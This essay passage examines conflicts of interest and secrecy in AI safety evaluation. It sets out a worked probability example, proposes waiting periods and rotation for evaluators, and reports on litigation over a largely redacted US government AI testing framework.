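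Suppose again that half of all safety claims are true. If an evaluator approves every true claim and a tenth of the false ones, its approval raises a reader's confidence from 50% to 91%. If a second evaluator also approves every true claim, but commercial or personal ties lead it to approve half of the false ones, its approval raises confidence only to 67%. Readers who don't know about the ties will trust the second evaluator too much. If they suspect every evaluator instead, they will trust the first too little.

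Excluding everyone with ties to AI companies would leave very few qualified people. NPR quotes an estimate that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. A waiting period like those used in banking is more practical. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking a paid job at a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar waiting periods for AI evaluators, and rotating them between assessments. But with rotation, each new team has to learn the company's systems from the beginning.

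### The unpublished US testing framework

Government evaluators don't need a developer's goodwill in the same way, but they can be secretive too. The Trump administration has a framework for evaluating which leading AI models companies can release, but hadn't published it by mid-September 2026. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, filed a freedom-of-information request and then sued to see it. The AI commentator Gary Marcus reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that the government released 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. They showed little more than that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions.

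Deana El-Mallawany, the lead lawyer on the case, objected that only a few of the most powerful political and economic actors would know the criteria and reasons for government decisions. El-Mallawany called this "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and said secrecy also makes mistakes harder to avoid. Marcus shares that view and doesn't give the government's side.

Governments have the same good reason as other evaluators to hide their test questions, but that reason doesn't apply to the general criteria, such as which dangers officials test for and who makes the final decision. If those are secret too, a general reader who hears that a model has passed can't know what it was tested for. A company that has already been through the process will know more, so secrecy could also give established developers an advantage over new ones.
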